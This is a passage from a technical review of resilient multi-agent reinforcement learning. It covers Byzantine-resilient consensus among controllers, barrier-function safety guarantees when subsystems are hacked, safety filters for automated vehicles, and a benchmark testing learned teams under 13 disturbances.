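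The usual condition for avoiding this is (2F + 1)-robustness, where F is the largest number of false senders among any healthy controller's neighbours. For any two separate groups in the network, at least one must contain a controller with 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. With F = 1, that controller has at least three outside neighbours. It may drop one of their values as extreme, and another may be false, but it still uses an honest one. Checking this condition is hard, since 30 controllers form about 100 trillion such pairs of groups and no known method is fast for every network.

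The protection also depends on choosing F correctly, and common-cause failures make that difficult. If 30 controllers share a password, a fully connected network needs another 61 with different passwords to tolerate the theft of the shared password.

### How close trimming gets

Xie and colleagues added trimming to QD-learning and proved that each healthy controller's Q-values end up within R of the correct ones. R is the largest difference between the Q-values that any two healthy controllers would learn alone from their own rewards. The healthy controllers still find the best policy if the Q-values of different actions are at least 2R apart.

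This condition is hard to meet. If two controllers' rewards differ by up to 1 point per step and γ is 0.9, R can be as large as 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the best action may have to be 20 points better than the second best. If all the healthy controllers receive the same reward, R is zero and they learn the correct values.

*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studies larger systems, in which each controller estimates values from a list of parameters instead of a table. Methods that remove an attacker's influence on the whole list need more honest controllers as the list gets longer. Many methods therefore trim each parameter separately, which lets an attacker distort the list as a whole. In one example, three honest controllers earn 1, 2 and 3 points in a certain state, while an attacker keeps sending the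 same two false parameters. Despite trimming, the honest controllers' estimate of their average reward in that state rises above 3, more than any of them earns.

The remedy is to trim a single number per neighbour. In a linear model, the estimate is a weighted sum of features of the state, and each correction by an honest controller changes all the parameters in fixed proportions that every controller knows. A controller can therefore use a neighbour's list to calculate the approximate size of that neighbour's latest correction, then trim these sizes, so an attacker who sends a long list in effect controls only one number.

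Figura and colleagues proved that policies learned this way converge to a neighbourhood of a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. They assume that at most H controllers are compromised, that the network is (2H + 1)-robust and that the attackers' own policies eventually settle. The neighbourhood grows with the differences between the healthy controllers' rewards.

They tested a version with neural networks, which the proof does not cover, on five controllers that each had to reach a target on a six-by-six grid without colliding. In three scenarios, one controller was compromised and either ignored its neighbours' values, sent constant values, or tried to minimise the others' return. Without trimming, the other controllers learned poor policies in all three scenarios. When these controllers dropped the highest and the lowest value, they learned nearly optimal policies. Trimming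 made almost no difference when there was no attack.

### Why the exact average is out of reach

No better filter could remove the remaining error in every case. Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove this in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, using an attacker whose compromised controller behaves exactly like a healthy one. Suppose that controllers 1 to 5 always receive rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. If controller 1 is compromised, the average reward of the healthy controllers is 3.5, and if controller 5 is compromised, the average is 2.5. Controllers 2, 3 and 4 receive the same messages in both cases, so they must reach the same answer in both, and it is wrong in at least one.

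The theorem concerns evaluating a given policy, but a small extension shows why the same problem affects choosing the best one. Suppose policy A gives the controllers these five rewards and policy B gives each of them 3. If the first controller is compromised, policy A is better for the healthy ones, but if the fifth is compromised, policy B is better. No learning method can be sure of choosing correctly in both cases.

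Hairi and colleagues also considered a weighted average, in which some healthy controllers may count more than others. If up to f controllers send false data, any method may leave at least f healthy controllers out of the average. For example, if two of ten controllers are compromised, the rewards of two of the eight healthy ones may have no influence on the result.

Xie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Any method that always finds the best policy when every controller is honest must accept the rewards each controller reports. An attacker who knows the others' rewards can then report false rewards that cancel them out, so that the team learns whatever policy suits the attacker. Nobody can detect this, because an honest controller might really have had those rewards. In general, a method that resists such an attacker cannot also be optimal when there is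 no attack.

Controllers that agree with each other can still be wrong. Hairi and colleagues tested several filters on ten controllers, two of them compromised. One filter, Krum, which adopts the single report closest to a set of others, led the healthy controllers to agree closely on poor estimates. The researchers' own method, which uses the trimmed mean, did best overall, but they prove only that the healthy controllers eventually agree, and the agreed value may keep changing.

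### Attacks on the links alone

Two papers from 2026 avoid the impossibility result by assuming a weaker attacker. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* covers tables of Q-values, and *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) extends the approach to actor-critic learning. "Fully" means that the controllers reach exactly the same result as they would without an attack.

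In both papers, every controller is honest, and the attacker can only alter or block messages on a limited number of links. All five rewards in the example above therefore belong in the average, so the correct average is always 3. The controllers only need to find out what each of them actually sent.

The Q-learning version does this at every step by checking several copies of each message:

1. Each controller sends its current Q-value, labelled with its own number, to its neighbours.
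2. Each discards messages with duplicate labels or its own label, then forwards the rest to its neighbours.
3. For every other controller, it counts the matching copies it has received and accepts a value only if at least 3F + 1 copies agree.
4. It uses the accepted values in the QD-learning update.

F is the number of links that the attacker can corrupt in each of the two rounds of messages. An attack on one link in the first round can give false values to the controllers at both ends, so up to 2F controllers may pass on false copies. The attacker can corrupt another F copies in the second round. So at most 3F copies are false, and any value with 3F + 1 matching copies must be genuine. With F = 1, a controller needs four matching copies.

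For this to work, two controllers that learn from each other must have at least 6F + 1 routes between them, counting a direct link and routes through one common neighbour. With F = 1 they need seven routes, so if the attack spoils three, four good copies still arrive. Every other pair must have no direct link and no common neighbour. The pairs with enough routes must also connect the whole network.

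The all-or-nothing rule ensures that if one controller accepts another's value, the second also accepts the first's, which trimming does not guarantee. In the example with estimates of 10, 12 and 17, suppose the first controller drops the 17 as extreme while the third still uses every value. One round then gives 10.4, 12.6 and 14.6, and the average falls from 13 to 12.5 although no controller has sent false data. Two-way acceptance prevents this drift, and the paper proves that every controller's Q-values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1, provided the controllers keep trying every action in every state.

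Engineers can check the network condition quickly, with roughly 27,000 basic operations for 30 controllers, but meeting it is harder. The paper's design links each of 6F + 1 core controllers to every other controller. With ten controllers and F = 1, this takes 42 of the 45 possible links. Forwarding also adds traffic, since a controller with nine neighbours may have to send each of them nine values.

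The actor-critic version can work with fewer links, partly because F now limits the total number of messages the attacker can corrupt across both rounds. It requires r routes between controllers that learn from each other, where r is more than 2F, and accepts a message when r − F copies match. Other pairs may have at most r − 2F − 1 routes. With F = 1 and r = 3, two matching copies are enough, and the same design for ten controllers needs 24 links.

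Lee and Panagou prove that, with linear models, the estimates of value and reward converge to the same limits as they would without an attack. The policy converges to a point that it could also have converged to without an attack, but this may not be the best policy. "Fully resilient" is therefore a weaker claim here than in the Q-learning paper.

If all the controllers are honest, digital signatures could also expose altered messages with fewer links. Signatures could not recover a blocked message, however, so spare routes would still be useful.

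### Two tests with ten robots

In the Q-learning test, ten robots had to learn which pair to assign to each of six tasks. In each round of messages, the attacker inserted a value of 10,000 on one randomly chosen link. The new method found the best pair for every task, while QD-learning with trimming chose the wrong pair for four of the six.

The false values probably did little harm to the trimming method, because 10,000 is always among the values it drops. The experiment was also unusually hard for trimming, because only robots assigned to a task bore its cost. The robots with the most relevant information therefore reported unusual values, which trimming tends to discard. The gap might be smaller where the robots' costs are more alike.

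The actor-critic test had ten robots form a circle around a landmark. Lee and Panagou trained neural networks for 10,000 episodes, with five random seeds, while an attacker altered messages on one or two links. Their method earned about as much reward as ordinary training without an attack. A trimmed-mean method and a 2024 projection method by several members of Figura's group earned less. The robots' communication network always had enough links to meet the condition Lee and Panagou's method requires, so the test does not show how the method performs with too few.

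### Genuine messages and harmful actions

The new filter checks whether anyone changed a message on the way, not whether it was true when sent. If a compromised controller sends 1,000 to all its neighbours, they forward it unchanged, and the matching copies pass the filter. The update then averages the accepted values without trimming, so the compromised controller can pull the others towards 1,000. The older trimmed mean is safer against a compromised controller. The attackers in Poland took over the devices themselves, a case neither 2026 paper covers.

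Filtering also cannot reverse a harmful action, as Sun and Wang stress. Suppose a hacked inverter sends accurate value estimates while it drives up the voltage. Its messages pass every filter because they are true. If the high voltage loses the team 100 points per step and the healthy inverters can make up for at most 40, then even with perfect communication they can at best learn to reduce the loss to 60.

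Most of these studies assume that no controller takes harmful actions. Xie and colleagues have a trusted global controller choose every action, because hostile inputs to the system would be hard to predict. In Hairi and colleagues' model, compromised controllers follow their policies and falsify only their messages.

Figura and colleagues allow compromised controllers to take harmful actions, but the healthy ones learn only the best response to those actions. This is why the proof requires the attackers' policies to converge. An attacker who behaves well throughout training and turns hostile in operation would leave the healthy controllers with policies suited to a cooperative partner.

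## Guaranteed safety limits when part of a coupled system is compromised

No learning method can guarantee safety when the healthy parts of a system have too little control to make up for a hacked one. When they have enough, engineers can sometimes prove it in advance. In *A Compositional Approach to Safety-Critical Resilient Control for Systems with Coupled Dynamics*, Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2022) calculate how far compromised parts can push a system toward a safety limit, then work out how the healthy parts must act so that the system never crosses it.

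### A barrier for one room

A safe set is the set of states that meet a safety limit. Engineers describe it with a function h(x) of the state x that is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a room that must stay at 18°C or above, h(x) = x − 18, where x is the temperature in °C.

The room stays in the safe set if h never drops below zero. One way to ensure this is to restrict how fast h may fall, and to tighten the restriction as the limit gets closer:

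rate of change of h ≥ −η(h)

Here η is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the controller has a permitted action that satisfies this condition.

Suppose it is 0°C outside, the room loses a tenth of the temperature difference every hour, and the heater can add up to 3 degrees an hour. With η(h) = 0.5h, the condition requires the following:

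| Room temperature | h | Heat loss (degrees per hour) | Permitted fall (degrees per hour) | Least heating (degrees per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22°C | 4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 20°C | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 18°C | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

If the temperature outside drops to −15°C, a room at 18°C loses 3.3 degrees an hour, which is more than the heater can replace. Then h is no longer a control barrier function, and nobody can guarantee the limit.

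A safety filter applies such a condition to the actions of another controller, for example a learned policy. If the room is at 20°C and the policy outputs 0.5 degrees of heating, the filter raises this to 1.0. It would leave an output of 1.5 unchanged.

### Counting the worst that a hacked part can do

In a coupled system, the state of each part affects the others. Al Maruf and colleagues divide such a system into protected subsystems, which they assume keep working correctly, and vulnerable ones, which may fail or come under an attacker's control at any time. An attacker who controls a vulnerable subsystem can choose any action its actuators allow.

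The rate of change of h is a sum of contributions, one from each subsystem. For a vulnerable subsystem i, the intrinsic resilient-safety index is the lowest contribution that its own dynamics can make:

γᵢ = min (∂h/∂xᵢ) Fᵢ,self(xᵢ, uᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the subsystem's state and uᵢ its action. Fᵢ,self is the part of its rate of change that depends on nothing outside it, and ∂h/∂xᵢ is how strongly h responds to xᵢ. The minimum runs over all safe states and all permitted actions. (The Greek letters follow the paper, so γ is not a discount factor here.)

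The coupled resilient-safety index, β, covers the influence of neighbours on the vulnerable subsystems, all taken together:

β = min Σ (∂h/∂xᵢ) Fᵢ,coupled(x, uᵢ)

A negative index means that the vulnerable subsystems may be able to push the system towards its limit. To prevent this, each protected subsystem i has to choose an action that satisfies

(∂h/∂xᵢ) Fᵢ(x, uᵢ) ≥ αᵢ [ −η(h(x)) − β − Σ γⱼ ]

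where Fᵢ is its full rate of change and the sum runs over the vulnerable subsystems j. The shares αᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In words, the protected subsystems must together raise h fast enough to cancel the worst possible harm, minus whatever fall the barrier condition still allows.

Suppose two vulnerable subsystems have indices of −3 and −2, and β is −1. At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the protected subsystems must together raise h at a rate of at least 6, so two with equal shares must each contribute at least 3. Further inside the safe set, where h = 4 and η(h) = 0.5h = 2, a total rate of 4 is enough.

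The proof adds the subsystems' contributions. The protected subsystems contribute at least −η(h) − β − Σγⱼ and the vulnerable ones at least β + Σγⱼ, so the total is at least −η(h), as the barrier condition requires. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails it may still be safe.

This works without detecting the attack, because the protected subsystems always allow for it. The sum includes every vulnerable subsystem, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker uses a stolen password to take control of all of them at once. However, moving a subsystem from the protected list to the vulnerable one usually increases the harm to cancel, and always leaves fewer subsystems to cancel it.

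Al Maruf and colleagues work out by hand one family of systems, in which the subsystems pull one another's states together. A subsystem that settles quickly does less harm through its own dynamics, but in this family only strong coupling makes it settle quickly. With one vulnerable subsystem and all other constants set to 1, raising the coupling strength from 1 to 5 improves γ from −0.5 to −0.1 but worsens β from −1 to −5.

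### Computing the indices

For larger systems, finding the exact minimum is usually hard. Al Maruf and colleagues instead look for a lower bound with sum-of-squares programming, which requires the dynamics and the limits to be polynomials. A sum of squares can never be negative, so rewriting x² − 4x + 5 as (x − 2)² + 1 proves that it is always at least 1.

The program searches for the largest γ for which the contribution minus γ, with extra terms that restrict the search to safe states and permitted actions, is a sum of squares. If the expression is quadratic, this γ is the exact index. Otherwise, the γ it finds may be lower than the true index, which makes the protected subsystems more cautious than necessary but not less safe.

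A similar program then searches for a policy, also a polynomial, for each protected subsystem. It can do this for each subsystem separately, before the system goes into operation. If it finds no policy, it may still find one for a smaller safe set. Some simple systems need less computation. In a monotone system, for example, where larger states and actions always produce larger rates of change, the index is the value at one corner of the safe set.

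### Three rooms and one hacked heater

The case study has three rooms in a ring. Each exchanges heat with the other two, loses heat to the outside at −1°C, and has a heater at 50°C. An attacker controls the heater in room 1 and can set it anywhere from 0 to 0.6. The settings in rooms 2 and 3 range from −2 to 2, where a negative value removes heat.

One test required the average temperature to stay between 15°C and 20°C, with

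h = (average − 15)(20 − average)

Solving the program gave γ = −22.05 and β = −2.636. At either limit, the two healthy rooms, 2 and 3, must therefore raise h at a combined rate of at least 24.686. If all three rooms are at 15°C and the healthy rooms contribute equally, each must set its heater to at least 0.46 according to the paper's equations. In the simulation, the average stayed within its range for all 50 time steps.

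The index is conservative here because one number has to cover every safe state. With every room at 15°C, the worst the attacker can do is switch the heater off, which lowers h at a rate of 12. A setting of 0.34 in each healthy room would cancel that, but the index requires more.

The calculation must also have relied on a temperature range for each room, which the case study does not give. Without one, an average of 15°C would allow one room to be at 100°C while the others freeze, and no finite index covers every such combination.

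In the other test, each room had its own range: 10–16°C for room 1, 15–22°C for room 2 and 14–25°C for room 3. The healthy heaters can affect room 1 only through heat flowing between rooms, so Al Maruf and colleagues added a condition on the temperatures of rooms 2 and 3. All three rooms stayed within their ranges in the simulation, even though each started at the edge of its range and the attacker used the worst setting.

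The margin is thin, however. When room 1 is at 16°C with its heater at 0.6, it stops warming only if the other two rooms' temperatures add up to no more than about 29.6°C, and their lower limits already add up to 29°C. If the attacker could set the heater to 0.7, the sum would have to be below 29°C, and no policy could keep all three rooms within their limits.

### What the guarantee rests on

The argument therefore depends on the cap of 0.6. A cap is reliable if it comes from the size of a valve or a fuse, but not if it is a software setting that the attacker can change. The inverter attacks in the Berkeley tests worked by changing such settings.

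The guarantee also requires a model of the dynamics. Once the indices are known, the healthy controllers no longer need an exact model of the vulnerable subsystems, so an engineer might derive a safe bound from a device's rated power. The healthy controllers still need a correct model of their own dynamics, and the attacker must be unable to reach any controller on the protected list.

The safety guarantee also requires accurate measurements. Each protected controller's policy uses the state of the whole system, and the attack in the model changes actions but not measurements. If room 1 also reports a false temperature, the controllers in neighbouring rooms will use it to choose their actions.

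Getting information to every controller is hard even without an attacker. In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) design a filter that keeps the grid's frequency within limits after generation and demand fall out of balance. Their ideal filter needs a central computer and a model of the grid. They replace it with a version in which each inverter uses only its own estimates of the frequency and its rate of change. This version can let the frequency exceed the limits, but they derive bounds on how far.

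A barrier also needs a rule for what happens after a shock pushes the system outside the safe set. In *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues (2026) require the total violation across all subsystems to keep shrinking until the system is safe again, though individual violations can grow temporarily. If two subsystems exceed their limits by 4 and 0, a step to 2 and 1 is acceptable because the total falls from 4 to 3. This rule adds resilience to a method otherwise designed for robustness. They tested it on a line of miniature race cars, but their proof assumes a perfect model and no compromised controllers.

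### A filter around learned driving policies

The best recent evidence on combining barriers with learned team policies comes from simulated traffic. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) put a filter around policies that often caused collisions.

At 10 metres per second, a car travels 1 metre in the 0.1 seconds between decisions but needs more than 8 metres to stop, even with full braking. A filter that checks only the next step can therefore let the car reach a point where no permitted action is safe. Xu and colleagues' filter predicts what would happen if every car braked to a standstill after the next step. It allows an action only if the cars would stay apart and inside their lanes, so braking always remains a safe option.

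They tested ten policies, which they had deliberately stopped training early, on models of a real roundabout and a real intersection:

| Filter | Collisions per km | Cars reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| Checks only the next step | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Predicts braking to a standstill | 0 | 1.20 |

Preventing collisions did not reduce the flow of traffic here, because collisions had been slowing it. In a simulation based on 1,264 recorded human drivers at the roundabout, the filtered policies cut the median travel time from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds without a collision. The main drawback was a less comfortable ride, since their jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was about four times as high. Too much caution did reduce the flow, with only 1.02 cars per second reaching their exit at the filter's most cautious setting.

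Training with the filter on also improved the policies. Xu and colleagues subtracted reward whenever the filter had to change an action. No cars collided during this training. Afterwards, the policies caused 0.04 collisions per km with the filter off, down from 0.89.

The guarantee depends on every car cooperating and reporting its true position, speed and route. Suppose two cars travel 2 metres apart at 10 metres per second. The filter accepts this because both would brake equally hard. If an attacker controls the rear car and keeps its speed constant while the front car brakes fully, the cars collide in about 0.8 seconds. Al Maruf and colleagues' approach would require the healthy cars to allow for the worst the hacked car could do, and dense traffic may not leave them enough room.

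*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Control* describes learned controllers that handle equipment faults in a working beverage factory. They pump cleaning fluid through the pipes and must keep the flow at or above 1.5 litres per second despite worn equipment and failing sensors. The factory has too few sensors for an ordinary barrier function, so the controllers learn the limits in training, with extra safety margins, and a further layer corrects unsafe actions.

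The policies never broke a safety limit over six months and hundreds of production cycles, and they kept 85–92% of their simulated performance when moved to the factory without further training. This is an impressive record for a real plant, but weaker evidence than a proof. Even 300 cycles without a violation would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of about 1% per cycle, and an attacker would look for weaknesses that ordinary wear may not expose.

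### Guarantees or learning

A guarantee has the advantage of needing no estimate of how likely an attack is. Klima and colleagues' rule averages over possible loss of control, so how cautious it is depends on the assumed probability κ. Al Maruf and colleagues' condition is the same however often attacks occur. It also avoids Sun and Wang's problem of two worlds that look the same, because the designer uses the model to calculate what a compromised controller could do instead of having to observe an attack.

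But the model is often missing or wrong, as it would have been for Spain's relays in 2025. A learned policy can train on many variations of an uncertain model or, as in the beverage factory, learn to work with few sensors.

Guarantees can also be too strict. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) tested a filter that allowed for the worst possible disturbance. It usually found a permitted action, but mostly found none when the filter was needed because one controller was close to its limit. Always allowing for the worst case may also be unnecessary if attacks end. *A Compositional Resilience Index for Computationally Efficient Safety Analysis of Interconnected Systems* (2023) therefore describes subsystems that lose their safe policy for a while and then recover.

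Another objection is computing time. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) argues that checking limits during operation can become difficult as the number of controllers grows. Xu and colleagues' results support this for a central filter, which took longer than the available 0.1 seconds once there were 20 cars. When each car ran its own filter, the average time rose only from 3.3 milliseconds with 2 cars to 8.0 milliseconds with 50. Computing time therefore seems a weaker objection than the need for a model, at least where each controller has few neighbours.

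Controllers that have learned safety limits still need protection in operation. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) found that teams trained to respect safety limits can still break them when an attacker alters some controllers' sensor readings. The paper's upper bound on the added harm grows with the square of the number of controllers affected.

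*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a choice between strong guarantees that need detailed knowledge of the system and learned barriers that scale more easily but give weaker guarantees. A designer can choose differently for each limit. For example, a transformer's maximum temperature depends on fairly well-known physics, so a filter can enforce that limit while a learned policy distributes the load within it.

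## A benchmark of learned teams under 13 kinds of disturbance

Researchers usually test a defence on a few tasks of their own choosing, against the kind of failure they designed it for. It is then hard to tell whether a team that copes with one failure would cope with another. In their *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in October 2025, Li and colleagues trained thousands of teams without disturbances and then exposed them all to the same 13. (Simin Li, who led this study, also led the 2023 work on compromised teammates with hidden types.)

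### What the 82,620 experiments were

The teams worked on 18 tasks in four simulated environments:

| Environment | Tasks | Controllers | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6, such as stacking blocks or passing an object from one hand to the other | 2 hands | about 80 |
| Drone swarms | 6, such as flying in formation or swapping places among obstacles | 2 in the paper's examples | about 1,600 |
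| Traffic | 3, with traffic lights or columns of cars | 25 lights, or 7 or 8 cars | about 1,000 |
| Grid voltage | 3, on networks with 33, 141 and 322 buses | 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters | about 200 |

Li and colleagues used three actor-critic methods. MADDPG adds random noise to the controllers' actions throughout training. MAPPO instead rewards policies for staying partly random. HAPPO is a related method for teams whose members differ.

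They trained each method with default settings, then changed one setting at a time. These settings, known as hyperparameters, are choices that the designer makes before learning starts, such as the size of the neural network or the learning rate. Varying 15 of them produced 34 versions. Each version went through training on every task with five random seeds, followed by 27 tests: one without a disturbance, 13 during a disturbance and 13 after a disturbance had ended. That makes

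5 seeds × 34 versions × 18 tasks × 27 tests = 82,620

By this count there were 3,060 trained teams. The work took about 230,000 hours of computing, or 26 years on a single graphics card. The true number of tests may be higher, because the count does not multiply by the three methods. Trying every listed setting with each method that supports it would give about 70 versions instead of 34.

### Robustness and resilience as formulas

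Li and colleagues define the two qualities as expected returns:

J_robust(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ | s₀ ∼ ρ₀, disturbance u continues ]

J_resilience(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ | s₀ ∼ ρᵤ, no further disturbance ]

Here π is the team's policy, rₜ the reward at step t and γ the discount factor. Both formulas average over the disturbances u in a chosen set. For robustness, the team starts from a normal state, drawn from the distribution ρ₀, and the disturbance lasts the whole episode. For resilience, the team starts from a state left by the disturbance, drawn from ρᵤ, and there is no further disturbance.

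Suppose a team earns 100 points in an ordinary episode, 60 during a disturbance, and 90 when it starts from the state the disturbance left. Its robustness is 60 and its resilience is 90, because both scores are returns rather than shares of normal performance. A second team that earns 50 points ordinarily and 45 under the same disturbance has a lower robustness score, even though it keeps 90% of its normal performance and the first team keeps only 60%.

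Two examples with pairs of drones show that a team can be robust or resilient without being both. In the first, each drone had to fly to its own target while an attacker slightly falsified both drones' observations. The drones got close to their targets, but the errors kept pushing them away, so the team was not robust. It was resilient, because the drones flew to their targets without trouble once the attack stopped.

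In the second example, two drones shared a target, and the disturbance added obstacles and made them larger. The drones still reached the target, with minor collisions. Li and colleagues then removed the disturbance and restarted the drones from where it had left them, which was closer to the target than any starting position in training. One drone accelerated too hard, overshot and had to turn back, and both then struggled to hover in place. This team was fairly robust but not resilient. (The appendix has the two labels the wrong way round, but the descriptions of the flights are clear.)

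Li and colleagues blame state aliasing, in which a controller's recent observations closely resemble ones from training but require a different response. The second example also shows how narrow this kind of resilience is. The drones were undamaged and already near their target, so the test measured how they handled an unfamiliar start. In Poland, recovery meant repairing or replacing controllers. This formula doesn't cover that, because every controller in the benchmark works again as soon as the disturbance ends.

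### The 13 disturbances

Twelve of the disturbances affect what the controllers observe or do:

| | Random | Greedy attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Noise | The false observation that changes the controller's next choice the most | False observations from an attacker trained to do lasting harm |
| Actions | Random actions | The action with the lowest Q-value | Actions from an attacker trained to lower the team's reward |

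Each of the six comes in two forms. One affects every controller with strength ε = 0.1, and the other affects a single controller with ε = 0.2.

A greedy attack looks only one step ahead. Against observations, it uses the policy's gradient, as Chung and Zhang's attacker did. The learned attack first picks a target action, then searches for a false observation that leads the controller to take it. A greedy attack on actions uses Q-values, which some methods don't have. For those methods, the attacker picks the action to which the policy assigns the lowest probability. That action may be harmless, so the attack is probably milder for these methods than for others.

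For actions, ε is a probability. The policy that a disturbed controller actually follows is

(1 − ε) π + ε π̂

where π is its own policy and π̂ the random or hostile one. This is the same kind of mixture as in Klima and colleagues' κ rule. At ε = 0.2, the controller still follows its own policy in 80% of steps. In a voltage episode of 200 steps it loses control about 40 times, but the losses are scattered. If they are independent, the chance of losing ten given steps in a row is about one in ten million.

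The form that affects every controller does not represent a common-cause failure either. With 38 inverters and ε = 0.1, an average of 3.8 lose control at each step. If the inverters lose control independently, half of them do so at the same step about once in two billion steps.

The appendix describes one exception, in which the learned attacker holds a single controller with probability 1, but the main text gives 0.2 for all the single-controller tests. If the appendix is right, one of the 13 disturbances represents the complete loss of a controller for a whole episode, and if the main text is right, none of them does.

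Disturbing a single controller also affects a much larger share of the team's actions in some tasks than in others. With two robot hands, disturbing one of them in 20% of steps affects 10% of the team's actions. With 38 inverters, it affects about 0.5%.

The thirteenth disturbance changes the environment. Li and colleagues drew 50 sets of conditions at random, for example with heavier demand on the grid or larger obstacles for the drones, and recorded the worst result. But some of the changes affect the scoring instead of the physical conditions. In the voltage tasks, the upper voltage limit ranges from 0.705 to 1.305 and the lower limit from 0.65 to 1.25. If the program draws the two limits independently, the lower one is above the upper one about 41% of the time, and no voltage can satisfy both. The worst of 50 results would then almost certainly come from limits that are impossible to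 meet, or from conditions nearly as bad, and would be a poor measure of the policy.

### When good cooperation is enough

Li and colleagues define "cooperation" as a team's return without any disturbance. Under mild disturbances, teams that cooperated well also tended to be robust and resilient. This link weakened as disturbances removed more performance. The correlation between severity and the strength of the link was 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Under severe disturbances, robustness and resilience also had little connection to each other.

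The correlation under mild disturbances is high partly because these disturbances barely change the scores. Suppose three teams earn 100, 80 and 60 points, and a mild disturbance takes 1 to 3 points from each. Their robustness scores are then almost the same as their ordinary returns, and their ranking cannot change. If a severe disturbance instead leaves them with 10, 30 and 20 points, every team's rank changes. The high correlation under mild disturbances is therefore weak evidence that good cooperation protects a team.

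Li and colleagues' practical advice still seems right. They recommend just training the team to perform well for small disturbances, and using methods designed for robustness or resilience for large ones. The failures in Poland, Spain and Texas were all large disturbances, so a good score in normal operation would not have shown how well a policy would cope with them.

None of the three methods was clearly more robust or resilient overall. MADDPG did better when something disturbed the actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO did better when the observations were wrong. MADDPG's advantage makes sense, because its controllers train with noisy actions throughout. The policies of the other two become more predictable during training, so their controllers get less practice with unexpected actions. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO under false observations to a critic that uses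 information about the whole team, but MADDPG has such critics too, so that cannot be the full explanation.

### Protection that does not carry over

Li and colleagues calculated how closely the scores under each pair of disturbances were related, to find out whether protection against one disturbance carries over to another. The scores for two disturbances of the same type, such as two attacks on observations, tended to rise and fall together. The relationship was significantly weaker between different types, such as an attack on observations and one on actions. It was also weaker between disturbances to one controller and disturbances to all of them.

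The paper overstates its result by calling these pairs "uncorrelated", since its tests show only that the correlations are lower. The tests also seem to count each pair twice. The reported statistics imply 156 correlations for the comparison between types, but 13 disturbances form only 78 pairs. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistics. The difference between observations, actions and environment would remain significant, but the difference between one controller and all of them probably would not.

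Two earlier methods fit the pattern. M3DDPG trained teams to handle small changes in every teammate's actions, but they failed when a single controller's actions changed a lot. Li and colleagues also describe their own method, EIR-MAPPO, as vulnerable to false observations, although it coped well with noisy ones in 2023. How far its protection extends may therefore depend on the attack.

A designer therefore cannot use one test score in place of the others. For example, a team of inverters that passes a test with hacked neighbours still needs a separate test with broken voltage sensors.

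### Settings that matter more than the method

In 9 of the 18 tasks, the training settings affected performance more than the choice between MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. Changing one setting could alter cooperation by up to 190%, robustness by 1,123% and resilience by 1,058%, depending on the task.

The huge percentages come partly from how Li and colleagues measure change:

change = (R_new − R_default) / (R_default − R_untrained)

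Each R is a return. Suppose an untrained team earns −200, a team trained with the default settings earns −100, and one trained with a new setting earns −50. The change is 50/100, or 50%. If the default team learned almost nothing useful for a certain disturbance and earns −195, the same 50-point rise, to −145, counts as 50/5, or 1,000%. A large percentage can therefore reflect a weak starting point. To limit this effect, Li and colleagues replaced the most extreme values with less extreme ones when computing their averages.

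Several settings usually helped. The first was to keep the best version of a team found during training instead of the last. A team's ordinary return may stop changing while its robustness keeps rising and falling, so the last version is often not the best. On average, this setting alone raised cooperation by 2.85%, robustness by 13.62% and resilience by 2.48%. But the program chose the best version by measuring robustness and resilience during training, which requires knowing the disturbances in advance. The gain would probably be smaller against an unfamiliar attack.

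Letting the critic learn faster than the actor also helped. The actor relies on the critic's estimates, so these need to stay accurate as the policy changes. Most published code uses the same learning rate for both.

A third improvement is to use Leaky ReLU units in the neural network instead of the common ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and some units get stuck at zero throughout training. A disturbance can suddenly activate them, which adds errors that training never corrected. Leaky ReLU lets a small part of a negative input through, so units rarely get stuck.

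Two standard techniques, GAE and PopArt, made the teams worse on average. GAE estimates how much better an action turned out than expected by combining the critic's predictions over many steps. PopArt rescales the returns the critic has to predict. Li and colleagues suspect that GAE works well when rewards are frequent and steady, but accumulates errors when rewards are sparse or vary a lot. Tests on other benchmarks support this. Switching GAE off reduced the return from 19,273 to 6,629 on a simulated running robot with steady rewards, but made almost no difference in two StarCraft battles.

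Choosing the best settings for each task raised cooperation by an average of 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. Li and colleagues selected the settings by these same three scores, so the figures are probably somewhat too high. The baseline was also a single set of default settings for all 18 tasks, which few engineers would leave unadjusted.

The advice is less settled when settings are combined. A regression relating the combined gains to the effects of single changes gave negative weights to Leaky ReLU and to switching off GAE, whose benefits may overlap with those of other settings. Saving the best version and letting the critic learn faster still helped.

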